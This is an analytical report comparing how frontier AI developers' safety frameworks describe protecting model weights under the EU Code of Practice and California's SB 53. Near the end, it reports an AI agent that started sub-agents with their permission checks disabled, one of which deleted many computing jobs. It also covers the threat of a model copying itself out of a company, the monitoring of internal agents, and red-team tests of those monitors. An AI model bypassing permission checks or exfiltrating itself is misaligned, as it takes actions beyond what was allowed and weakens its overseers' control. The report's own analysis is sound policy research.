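Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that the framework covers how it protects model weights, and that much of the content grew out of practices it had followed for years.

The more consequential change was to the status of Anthropic's existing policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said the new document would be its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of best practice, even where it "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. Anthropic (2026) repeated this division in July in its Transparency Hub, a public overview of its safety practices.

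The division limits which of Anthropic's commitments are binding under SB 53. On a plain reading, the duty to follow a published framework applies to the compliance framework, so Anthropic can rewrite or fall short of the voluntary policy without breaching that duty. The voluntary policy had contained Anthropic's most detailed description of which attackers its ASL-3 security was meant to stop. In its announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies cannot quietly abandon their safety practices later, but the act ensures this only for practices that a company includes in its compliance framework.

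Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute examined a version from April and found that Anthropic's own commitments were less ambitious than the policy's recommendations for the industry. The policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that theft of their weights would not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections.

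Companies have a reasonable case for keeping their voluntary policies separate from the documents the law requires. The liability that discourages precise promises would also discourage ambitious ones, and a separate voluntary policy lets a company set a target it may miss. But the voluntary policy is less binding, and because it is more ambitious and better known, readers may assume that the law enforces it. This problem grows as the two documents diverge on security, and Anthropic has reserved the right to let them diverge.

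OpenAI made almost the same distinction five months later. It uses the Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements and the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. xAI and Meta each have a single framework.

Anthropic's compliance document has also moved closer to European law. The December announcement listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage and loss of control as the risks it covered. By July the list included harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the Code requires every signatory to assess. This widens the document's scope but has no direct bearing on weights.

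The Transparency Hub includes a little on security. Anthropic states that it protects its models during testing with two-party controls, multi-factor authentication and a check on each user's access. It also hires independent assessors to evaluate its security. The access controls and the independent assessments both appeared in some form in its ASL-3 report of May 2025, so they are evidence of continuity more than change.

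Anthropic's voluntary policy now promises an outside review about once a year. The reviewer will check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures but will not judge the results. The review could therefore confirm that Anthropic assessed its weight security on schedule without establishing that the security was adequate.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the companies with no framework

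In April 2026, Meta replaced its July 2025 framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta called the new version "more rigorous" in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The main addition on weights is a promise to publish a "preparedness report" for each frontier model Meta releases, including an overview of how it secures weights against "external or internal threats". The promise covers both closed and open releases, although Meta makes the weights public in an open release.

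The governance and transparency sections of Meta's framework do not name a law, but some of their wording is very close to SB 53. For example, Meta says that it may redact its reports to protect trade secrets and will explain its reasons as far as it safely can, which is nearly the same as the act's rule for frameworks. Searching for the names of laws would therefore understate how much legal language has entered these documents.

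Meta's earlier framework described hardly any security controls, and the new one mostly leaves them to be described in the reports. The Future of Life Institute's list of mitigations from the new framework includes filters, rate limits, identity checks and training models to refuse dangerous requests. These control how people use a model and would not stop anyone from stealing it.

There is a good baseline for Microsoft's and Amazon's security language, including the scores from Stelling and colleagues, but no documented change. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes both among the twelve companies with published safety policies. It is unclear whether either company has revised its security passage since then, because the Future of Life Institute's index leaves both out.

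If Microsoft or Amazon published no new text, that would not by itself suggest a breach. The Code does not generally require signatories to publish their frameworks, and SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to do so. A company with a detailed policy from early 2025 might also have had little to add.

Mistral AI is the clearest case of a signatory that has not published a safety framework. As of June 2026, ten months after the Code's duties began, the Future of Life Institute had found no public framework from Mistral, or from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Mistral may have sent one to the AI Office, or it may not have a model that poses systemic risk. Either way, the Code has not yet led to any public account of how the best-known European developer protects its weights.

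### Where the shared wording comes from

The new documents resemble each other, partly because the companies were working from the same laws. A template could also have contributed. METR wrote an example compliance framework for an imaginary developer and released it into the public domain, so any company can copy it without giving credit. An early version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) followed the Code's third draft, and the August 2025 edition drew mainly on the final text. METR revised it in November to cover SB 53 and added a key that marks which passages come from which law. METR wrote in the November edition that it did not believe the framework was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

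The template's summary of security covers encryption of weights, limits on unmonitored internal access and measures against insiders. OpenAI's framework has all of these and xAI's has some, but both companies could have taken them from the Code, which has the same items. Adopting something that METR added would be better evidence of its influence. In one of its August examples, METR requires security at RAND's SL3 before a company develops a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself. Neither OpenAI nor xAI included a rule like that. OpenAI credits METR with the original proposal for responsible scaling policies but does not mention the template. METR may have helped companies organise their documents, but there is little sign that it influenced what they wrote about weights.

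The evidence that companies borrowed from each other is much stronger. In its May framework, OpenAI says that its view of remaining risk accounts for "the scale and probability of harm" and that it will "incorporate appropriate safety margins". The sentences containing these phrases appear word for word in xAI's framework, published a month later. A March version of Anthropic's compliance framework, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's index, has close variants of both sentences.

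xAI's June text also includes a commitment to keep assessing "whether there are other risk domains where significant or severe risks may arise". Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026 contains the same words, again as quoted in the index.

OpenAI and xAI also describe their security in matching phrases. Both say their security standards are "supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations" and that access is "tightly managed". The matches could equally come from direct copying or a shared legal adviser. Either way, the wording is poor evidence of what happens inside a particular company, since two companies with very different security could publish the same sentences.

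Copying is not necessarily bad. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting every leading practice among its peers would score 54% on their scale, three times the median. But the sentences xAI shares with its competitors are mostly general statements about weighing risk. It did not copy OpenAI's language on multi-party approval or Anthropic's on limiting outgoing data, which would have told readers more about how it secures its weights.

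### Vocabulary, detail and promises

The table sorts the four companies' changes by what they would require a company to do. It covers security and closely related disclosure rules.

| | Legal vocabulary | More detail about existing controls | New promises | Dropped or vaguer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | "Security Goal"; SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | Three controls on weights; NIST and SOC 2 standards | Keep a Security Goal that covers state-sponsored actors, and review it yearly | Claim to stop a motivated non-state actor |
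| OpenAI | Four headings from Appendix 4 | Controls stated as facts; ISO standards | Publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days | Audits of robustness against identified threats, in the new document |
| Anthropic | Separate compliance framework; harmful manipulation added | Account of how it protects weights | Outside review of procedure about once a year, in the voluntary policy | Strong argument about theft, expected of the industry but not of Anthropic alone |
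| Meta | Redaction rule close to SB 53's | Little | Overview of weight security in each preparedness report | Nothing clear |

The middle column is uncertain because a control that appears in a framework for the first time may be new, or the company may have had it for years. xAI wrote in August 2025 that its security could already stop a motivated non-state actor. That would be hard to do without encryption and access controls, so the three controls it named in December were probably not new. The adoption of NIST 800-171 is more likely to be a real change between December and June, because it involves meeting many separate requirements, but xAI gave no date for it.

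Some of the new promises restate legal duties. OpenAI's 30-day rule is already in SB 53, and the Code already requires xAI to have a Security Goal. xAI's inclusion of state-sponsored attackers and Meta's overview of weight security for each model appear to go further than the laws require. The Code requires signatories to include a description similar to Meta's in their reports to the AI Office, but Meta has not signed it.

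In their new frameworks, neither xAI nor OpenAI commits to building a specific protection for weights that it does not already claim to have. Any evidence that the laws led either company to add such protections would have to come from other sources.

### The Future of Life Institute's assessment

The Future of Life Institute assessed the new frameworks in July 2026. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides. For safety frameworks, the panel gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

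The missing audits matter most for weight security, because outsiders cannot inspect a company's security themselves. The Future of Life Institute found no internal or external audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. It also reported that OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisers, and that xAI had not specified who makes decisions about releasing a model. A company with gaps like these can describe its controls in more detail without anyone designated inside the company, or anyone outside it, having to confirm that they work.

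The grades are a rough guide to the security passages because they cover whole frameworks, in which protecting weights is a small part, and because the institute's comparison sheets list older versions for two companies. The sheets list xAI's framework of August 2025, which xAI had replaced in December, and OpenAI's of April 2025, although OpenAI had published a new one six days before the evidence closed. xAI published another version in June, too late to count.

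Some of the criticism about audits would not apply to the newer texts. Both companies now cite SOC 2 evaluations, and OpenAI adds ISO certification. But these are general checks that many software companies pass, and neither company promises in its framework that an outsider will test whether any attackers, including those xAI names, could steal the weights.

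## Did developers name higher security levels?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both tied their security to named levels, and they have moved in opposite directions since the duties took effect. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise that it would protect its most capable models against state-level thieves regardless of what its competitors did. It now recommends that protection for the whole industry. In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised the level it recommends for models that could help people cause severe harm, but it does not commit to reaching that level. OpenAI and xAI cite general security standards, which do not specify what kind of attacker to defend against.

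### How a named level dropped out of the Code

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, apparently set SL3 as a minimum. The early edition of METR's example framework, which followed that draft, required security that meets "at least RAND SL3 security goals", and more for riskier models. This evidence is indirect, since METR sometimes adds suggestions of its own. The drafters presented the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as the basis for the final round of drafting, so any such minimum was removed between March and July. The final Code has each signatory write its own Security Goal instead.

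The change probably did little harm at the bottom of the scale. The Code's minimum attacker, a ten-person professional team with EUR 1 million, is close to SL3's and easier to test against than a numbered level. A company could hire such a team, give it that budget and see whether it reaches the weights.

Security goals above the minimum became much harder to compare across companies. If the Code had kept RAND's scale, a company that went further could have named SL4, and readers would have known that it claimed to stop routine operations by leading state hackers. Now a company can write "state-sponsored actors", as xAI did in June 2026, without saying which operations it means. The AI Office can compare companies more easily than the public can, because signatories must explain to it how far their measures align with guidance such as RAND's. It could rank the companies, but only after converting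 each company's goal to a common scale.

### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind released its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By February 2025, six months before the Code's duties began, Google DeepMind (2025) was recommending a security level for each of its "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. The table gives the levels in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April.

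| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as SL3 attackers |
| Greatly assist high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | States might want the model, but defences can adapt and higher security would slow innovation |
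| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | The harm would be slower, and society could defend itself |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress | SL3 | A thief could advance to more powerful models, but much of the acceleration comes from systems built around the model |
| Fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google, at a similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous capabilities |

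Google DeepMind created the level "SL2+", which adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors" to RAND's SL2. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes this as a higher bar for misuse risks than the framework's previous version set. The review's summary does not mention changes to the levels for AI research.

The increase looks like a response to the Code. SL2+ adds the two groups that every signatory's Security Goal must cover. Appendix 4 has counterparts to several of Google DeepMind's examples of extra measures: background checks, reviews of training data for signs of tampering, isolated environments for untrusted inputs, and simulated attacks. The framework also contains a phrase from that appendix, "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which OpenAI used as a heading a month later.

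It is less clear that Google DeepMind's actual security changed. Google DeepMind writes only that SL2+ "may include" the extra measures, and that the company's security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends. A company of Google's size very probably ran background checks on staff with sensitive access before April 2026. The new level may therefore just describe existing security more accurately.

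The label SL2+ is also confusing because it seems to address much the same people as SL3, which on RAND's scale should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Google DeepMind nevertheless treats SL3 as a further step, which may add measures to prevent any one person from accessing weights alone and to stop data from leaving its systems. Anthropic had put both kinds of control in place by May 2025 for a model that might help people make biological weapons. Under its framework, Google DeepMind would recommend them only for a model that substantially accelerates AI research.

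Two companies can also mean different things by the same RAND level. RAND describes each level by the attacker it should stop and by a list of suggested controls. Google DeepMind adopts the goals and principles but not the controls, citing RAND's warning that its lists are not "a compliance regime". When Google DeepMind names SL3, it is making a claim about which attackers its security should stop, and outsiders cannot verify that claim by checking for the controls on RAND's list.

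### Recommendations with exceptions

Google DeepMind does not promise to reach any of these levels, and the laws have not changed that. It presents each one as the minimum that the whole field should apply, as it did in February 2025.

Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind can go ahead with a dangerous model if the weights have the recommended protection, or if it "otherwise" judges the security adequate. It can base that judgement on finding that its security matches or exceeds what competitors apply to similar models. So if every company with a comparable model stopped at SL2, Google DeepMind could release its own at SL2 and still follow its framework. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

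Google DeepMind may also lower a recommended level when a model is no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. The Code has a similar exemption, but only for models that are less capable than one anyone can download. Google DeepMind's comparison could also include a rival's model that customers use online and whose weights are poorly secured.

There is a sensible argument for these exceptions when developers have similar models. If five companies have equally dangerous models and one has poor security, a thief will go to that one, and expensive protection at the other four achieves little for society. Google DeepMind makes this point about all its levels and most strongly about SL4, which it says the field must take on as a whole. But a developer with a clear lead holds weights that a thief cannot get anywhere else, so its security matters whatever its rivals do.

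The outside review criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. If Google relies on this framework to comply with California's SB 53, the state's Attorney General would have trouble showing that the company broke a recommendation with so many exceptions.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) required at least the ASL-4 security standard, which would protect model weights from state-level adversaries, for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic also expected to require ASL-4 for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It had not yet written the standard, but it promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold.

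Under the policy, if security fell short of ASL-3, Anthropic would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, the July 2026 edition, keeps this division, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. The capability thresholds changed between versions, so the rows below match only roughly.

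| Capability | Anthropic's security promise, May 2025 | What it plans alone, July 2026 | What it recommends to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make existing types of weapon | ASL-3 | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Helping expert teams develop new weapons | ASL-4 expected | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses | Roughly RAND SL4 |
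| Dramatically accelerating AI research | At least ASL-4 | Ambitious security research, and AI analysis of logs from all critical development work | Roughly RAND SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic's commitment on weights remains in place for models that can help with existing types of weapon, and its own plan looks stricter than the precautions it recommends to others. But for more capable models, it no longer promises unilaterally to stop states from stealing the weights.

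Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is also conditional. It would base the required security on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, and companies or countries inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats. If the United States and China both joined such a regime, for example, a developer might need less than SL4.

Anthropic began narrowing its promises before either law applied. In May 2025, it excluded more insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers. It wrote in its changelog that mass misuse was more likely to come from users getting around a model's safeguards than from theft, and that the "relatively small number" of employees capable of stealing weights did not change the risk much. This argument is reasonable for widespread misuse but less convincing for espionage, because a spy who wants a single copy needs only one employee with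 access.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

The main reason Anthropic gives for the 2026 rewrite is a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose influence over safety. Anthropic also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. It had expected more help from governments by the time the higher levels approached, but political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

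The problem of competition applies less directly to weight security than to a pause. Stronger security costs money and slows researchers down, but it also protects the asset that a company's rivals most want. A company therefore has commercial reasons to pay for some of it even if its rivals don't. Those reasons may not justify paying for SL4, where the attacker is a state and many of the people a theft would hurt are not customers or shareholders.

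Anthropic's example of an impossible requirement is SL5, which RAND described in 2024 as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. But the minimum in Anthropic's old policy was lower than SL5. A standard that protected weights against states in general would be closer to SL4, though Anthropic had warned in 2025 that more might be needed. Although the difficulty of SL5 is a good reason not to promise it, it is a weaker reason to stop promising SL4.

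*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports another justification. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because admitting it would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. A policy with lighter consequences should make the company more candid about what its models can do.

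Critics can point out that Anthropic itself says its policy compelled it to develop stronger safeguards, and that ASL-3 proved feasible at a reasonable cost. If a binding promise produced ASL-3, dropping that promise for the next level removes some of the pressure to build it. Anthropic replaced the promise with a public roadmap of goals, which it calls nonbinding and promises to grade itself on.

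Anthropic kept stronger promises for two situations. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and it can't yet match their protection. The first promise, at least as written, answers the objection about a developer with a clear lead. But in both situations Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and it expects that it often won't know.

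### The AI research threshold in November 2026

The change soon had practical consequences. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company can meet this threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. It judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

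Under the current policy, this finding calls for the measures Anthropic plans to take on its own, such as security research and comprehensive logs. It does not oblige the company to reach SL4 unless one of the two competitive situations also applies.

Under the policy of May 2025, a similar finding could have required ASL-4. The comparison is imperfect, because the old threshold concerned what a particular model could do, while the November decision rested on future models. However, the old policy also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the newer threshold in July. The old policy could well have required ASL-4 in 2026 or soon after.

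This episode gives some support to both sides. Anthropic declared the threshold met, which is what a policy with lighter consequences should encourage, but it did not have to show that its weights were safe from a state attacker. Zinner adds that readers cannot judge the decision because Anthropic has not published enough of the forecasts behind it.

### What ISO, SOC 2 and NIST standards measure

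OpenAI's and xAI's standards have one clear advantage over RAND's levels: independent auditors routinely check companies against some of them, whereas nobody issues a recognised certificate for SL3. But these audits don't establish whether a given attacker could steal the weights.

ISO 27001 certifies a company's system for managing information security. The company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks, chooses controls and explains why it left out any of the controls the standard lists. The auditor checks that the company follows this process and keeps improving it. Two certified companies can face the same spies and choose very different defences, because each decides how much risk to accept.

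A SOC 2 Type II report is closer to a test, but the company designs the controls that the auditor examines, to meet general criteria. For example, a company might promise to install urgent software updates within 14 days. The auditor would sample the updates and, if those were all on time, report no exceptions. Even if that report were accurate, an intruder could still steal the weights by using a flaw that the software's maker has not yet discovered, because no update for it would exist.

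NIST 800-171 is more prescriptive, with requirements in areas such as access control, logging and incident response. A company that met all of them would have a solid baseline. NIST also wrote a supplement, SP 800-172, with enhanced requirements for information that highly capable, persistent attackers are likely to target. Frontier model weights seem to belong in that category, but xAI's framework refers only to 800-171.

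General security standards are still useful. Many thefts start with a stolen password or an account that someone forgot to close, and basic controls prevent a lot of them. Anthropic's 2025 policy combined such standards with a definition of the attackers ASL-3 had to stop. It called for the company to align with standards such as SOC 2 and NIST 800-53 "and, as needed, extend" them, and for expert teams to test the result. A company that cites only the standards doesn't specify which attackers its controls must stop, so there is no basis for judging whether the controls are enough.

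### Why the laws allow a level to fall

Anthropic made its largest retreat while both legal duties were in force, and the rules on weight security do not forbid it. Even if Anthropic had put the promise about states in its compliance framework, which SB 53 makes binding, it could have removed the promise by publishing the new text and a justification.

Anthropic's remaining ASL-3 commitment roughly meets the Code's minimum for outside attackers, so withdrawing a promise about state attackers does not by itself take the company below that minimum. It might do so, however, under the requirement that a Security Goal cover any "other expected threat actors". Google DeepMind has written that state actors may want models that greatly assist cyberattacks, and Anthropic recommends that the industry prepare for attackers backed by top-tier states. These statements would make it awkward for either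 company to tell the AI Office that it does not expect states to try to steal its weights.

If the AI Office took that view, the Code could require some protection against states that neither company now publicly promises. The Office has not had to publish its interpretation of the phrase, and the public has no right to see the Security Goals in which companies respond to it.

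## Did hiring, spending or security controls change?

Anthropic reported new security work during 2026 and started using some of the resulting controls in production. But its public list of the main controls on weights was the same in August as in February, and it still did not claim that it could stop states that specifically target it. The evidence on hiring and spending is too limited to show a change. Most of the detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, so readers can infer little from it about other developers.

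Evidence about how developers secure their weights is strong if outsiders tried to defeat a control on weights and reported the result. It is moderate if a company reports that such a control is working, or if an outsider tested a related control. Plans, budgets, job advertisements and protections for something other than weights are weak evidence.

### Security staff

In May 2025, Anthropic said 5.2% of its employees worked on security. A later figure would show whether that share has grown. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about staffing on technical AI safety research teams, not on teams protecting weights. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, reporting ten or more people who work on product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's safeguards.

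Growth in security staff would be misleading even if every company published it. If a company grew from 1,000 to 2,000 employees in two years and its security staff grew from 52 to 104, it could truthfully announce that it had doubled its security staff, but their share of all employees would still be 5.2%.

The share can mislead too. If the same company had grown mainly by hiring salespeople and ended up with 78 security staff, the share would have fallen to 3.9%, even though 26 more people worked on security. It might be better to compare security staff with the number of employees who can access the weights, since a thief could exploit any of them. Headcounts also leave out work that software now does. By February 2026, a Claude model was checking proposed code changes at Anthropic for obvious security flaws.

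Faster hiring after August 2025 would not necessarily be a result of the law. In October 2024, a month before the Code's first draft, Anthropic planned to build an in-house security team with expertise in sophisticated attackers, insider risk and incident response. Some later hires may have been part of that plan.

Researchers could use archived job advertisements to compare hiring at companies the laws cover with hiring at similar companies they do not. For each month, they would calculate the share of each company's advertisements that were for jobs protecting weights or managing insider risk. The data would need to run from before the Code's first draft in November 2024 until after August 2026, when EU fines became possible.

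The researchers would also have to read the job advertisements. One that cites SB 53 is good evidence that the law influenced hiring, but if the job is to write the company's framework, it is weak evidence of better security. An advertisement for an engineer to manage encryption keys relates more directly to protecting the weights, even if it mentions no law. The appointment of a new security chief would be weaker evidence than either advertisement, because companies replace executives for many reasons.

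The figures from Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute don't come close to providing such a count, so it is still unclear whether the laws increased security hiring.

Growth also makes security budgets hard to interpret. AI companies spend so much on computing that security's share of their costs could fall even as their security improved.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with deadlines, first set in February 2026. Anthropic's voluntary policy requires the roadmap, so no law obliges the company to meet these goals. The table lists the goals most relevant to weight security and the progress Anthropic had reported on them by 19 October.

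| Goal | Deadline | Reported progress | Evidence on weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock-up of a research environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | Prototype built; some of the controls it calls for are going into production | Weak for the prototype, moderate for controls in production |
| Prototype that checks which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built, and running on live systems | Moderate for tampering, none for theft |
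| Central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats | 1 January 2027 | Not reported complete | Weak until it works |
| "A strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | In progress; two areas added in October | Weak so far |

In May, Anthropic delayed the mock-up to put the resources into the list of improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. This is the closest the roadmap comes to evidence on spending, though it gives no amounts. The delay suggests that Anthropic's security resources were limited enough that one project held back another.

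The mock-up mainly tested how much extreme security would slow Anthropic's staff down. The company put little work into the physical security that was supposed to go with it, so the exercise provided less evidence about whether such measures would stop a thief. In its May update, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future", which would be a substantial change if it happens.

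The second project lets Anthropic verify that a model's output came from a particular set of weights. If an intruder altered the weights or swapped them for others, the check should fail. But it would not detect a thief who copied the weights without changing the originals. While building the prototype, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all the text its models handle internally, and this has caught one harmless fault.

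The list of improvements may be the most important goal, because it covers many ordinary weaknesses that attackers use. Anthropic says that security depends on its weakest link, which makes "a strong majority" of the improvements an odd target. If Anthropic made 80 of 100 improvements, a thief could still get in through one of the other 20 weaknesses.

In October, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to the list, along with the security of the platforms its models run on. The Code also requires protection for sites that hold weights, but Anthropic's stated reason was that it is building its own data centres.

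The projects Anthropic passed over also suggest that the Code was not the main influence on the roadmap. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier versions, includes the candidates it considered in February. One was a study of whether confidential computing, which isolates data while a computer is using it, could cover a model's whole development. Another was a pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles. Both are close to measures in Appendix 4 of the Code, and Anthropic chose neither. This is only weak evidence, because Anthropic may have done similar work outside the roadmap and both projects were more ambitious than anything the Code requires.

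The deadlines seem to follow Anthropic's forecasts of AI progress, and none falls on a key date under the Code or SB 53. Anthropic thought AI might be able to do the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. In November, when it declared that its automated research threshold had been met, the deadline for its central records was still about seven weeks away. That decision was based on future models, so Anthropic had not necessarily missed its own target, but it had left itself little time.

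SB 53 may have affected the words Anthropic uses for its goals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator thezvi asked whether Anthropic had avoided the word "commitments" so that missing a goal would not violate SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. The post offers no evidence for this, though it would fit the legal incentive to publish looser promises.

### Weight protection in Anthropic's risk reports

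Anthropic's system cards, which accompany new models, mainly cover capabilities, limitations and safety tests, according to its Transparency Hub. Its fullest recent accounts of weight security are in its risk reports. The February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work has a section on the subject, as does Anthropic's first general Risk Report, from later that month.

In the general report, Anthropic names ten notable controls. Five of them had already appeared in its plans or reports by May 2025: limits on outgoing data, a second person's approval for access to weights, approved software only, hardware security keys and central monitoring. The other five are:

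- Only approved company devices can sign in to systems that hold weights.
- Cloud systems block attempts to save weights outside approved storage.
- Accounts with special privileges have to sign in again every hour.
- Barriers between networks make it harder for an intruder to move from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations, even if the login details are valid.

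The last of these would stop a thief from using a stolen login on their own computers, and hourly sign-ins shorten the time it works on any computer. This is moderate evidence, because Anthropic describes working controls that a thief would have to get past to reach the weights. It does not show that Anthropic added the five controls after the laws took effect, since they could have been among the 100 or more it reported in May 2025.

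The second Risk Report, published in August, covers February to July 2026, the months leading up to EU enforcement. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on a security blog, lists the same ten controls as in February. Anthropic may have improved the controls without changing the list. It redacted caveats on six of the ten, without identifying which six. In February it had redacted a note on only one, the rule about a second person's approval. The extra caveats could mean that the controls had more exceptions by August, or that Anthropic was disclosing more exceptions to readers of the full version.

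The same attackers also remained out of scope, including sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. In August, Anthropic added that no frontier developer could currently stop them.

Anthropic also expects its weights to become harder to protect. New computing capacity is coming online at providers with uneven security, which gives thieves more places to attack and reduces the benefit of keeping weights in a few locations. AI is strengthening attackers faster than defences are improving. And as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse its models or copy their abilities through normal access, thieves have more reason to steal the weights. If Anthropic is right, a company that kept the same controls would become more vulnerable to theft.

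Anthropic has also stopped defining ASL-3 by a list of required controls, which it found "overly rigid". The ten controls therefore describe what it does now, and it could replace any of them. Anthropic promises to maintain ASL-3 but says it cannot guarantee how well the protections will work against future attackers.

### Gaps in working controls

In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed several failures, which a list of controls would not reveal. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs.

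Anthropic noticed the deletions because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring records to confirm this. Copying weights would not have left such an obvious sign, although other controls, such as the cap on outgoing data, might have detected it. According to rud.is, Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

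In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to access several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not reach any weights. Separately, Anthropic discovered that filters meant to block dangerous biology questions had been off for its feedback contractors for eleven months. The same setting also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. These filters do not protect weights, but the episode shows how long a control can fail before a company notices.

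In its response to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI described a related control, a system that monitors the full activity of its standard internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that may break security rules. OpenAI explained that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could plausibly copy itself out of the company. The Code requires signatories to consider that threat, but OpenAI explained the control by what its models can do. The response is moderate evidence that OpenAI protects its weights, and it gives little reason to think the law is responsible.

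Google DeepMind said in the same survey that it had fully implemented every safeguard its framework required for the risks it had detected. But the framework's security levels are recommendations with broad exceptions, so this offers limited reassurance about the security of its weights.

The lack of a publicly known theft is not much evidence that controls work. As thezvi points out, a government could steal weights and keep quiet, or wait to use them until doing so was worth the consequences.

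### Outside tests, bounties and certificates

Outside tests could provide the strongest evidence, but most of the ones Anthropic has described aren't about theft. The Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, gives no start date for the bounty on security flaws or for the certificate.

| Date | Exercise | What it examined | Evidence on weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to March 2026 | Three weeks of attacks by a METR staff member | Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents | Moderate |
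| April to September 2026 | Bounties for defeating Anthropic's biological weapons filters | Whether users could get dangerous answers | None |
| May 2026 | METR's review of part of the February Risk Report | Anthropic's case on the risks of automated AI research | Weak |
| Listed in July 2026 | Bounties for security flaws, through the company HackerOne | Anthropic's software and systems | Weak without published findings |
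| Listed in July 2026 | ISO 42001 certificate | How Anthropic manages AI development | Weak |

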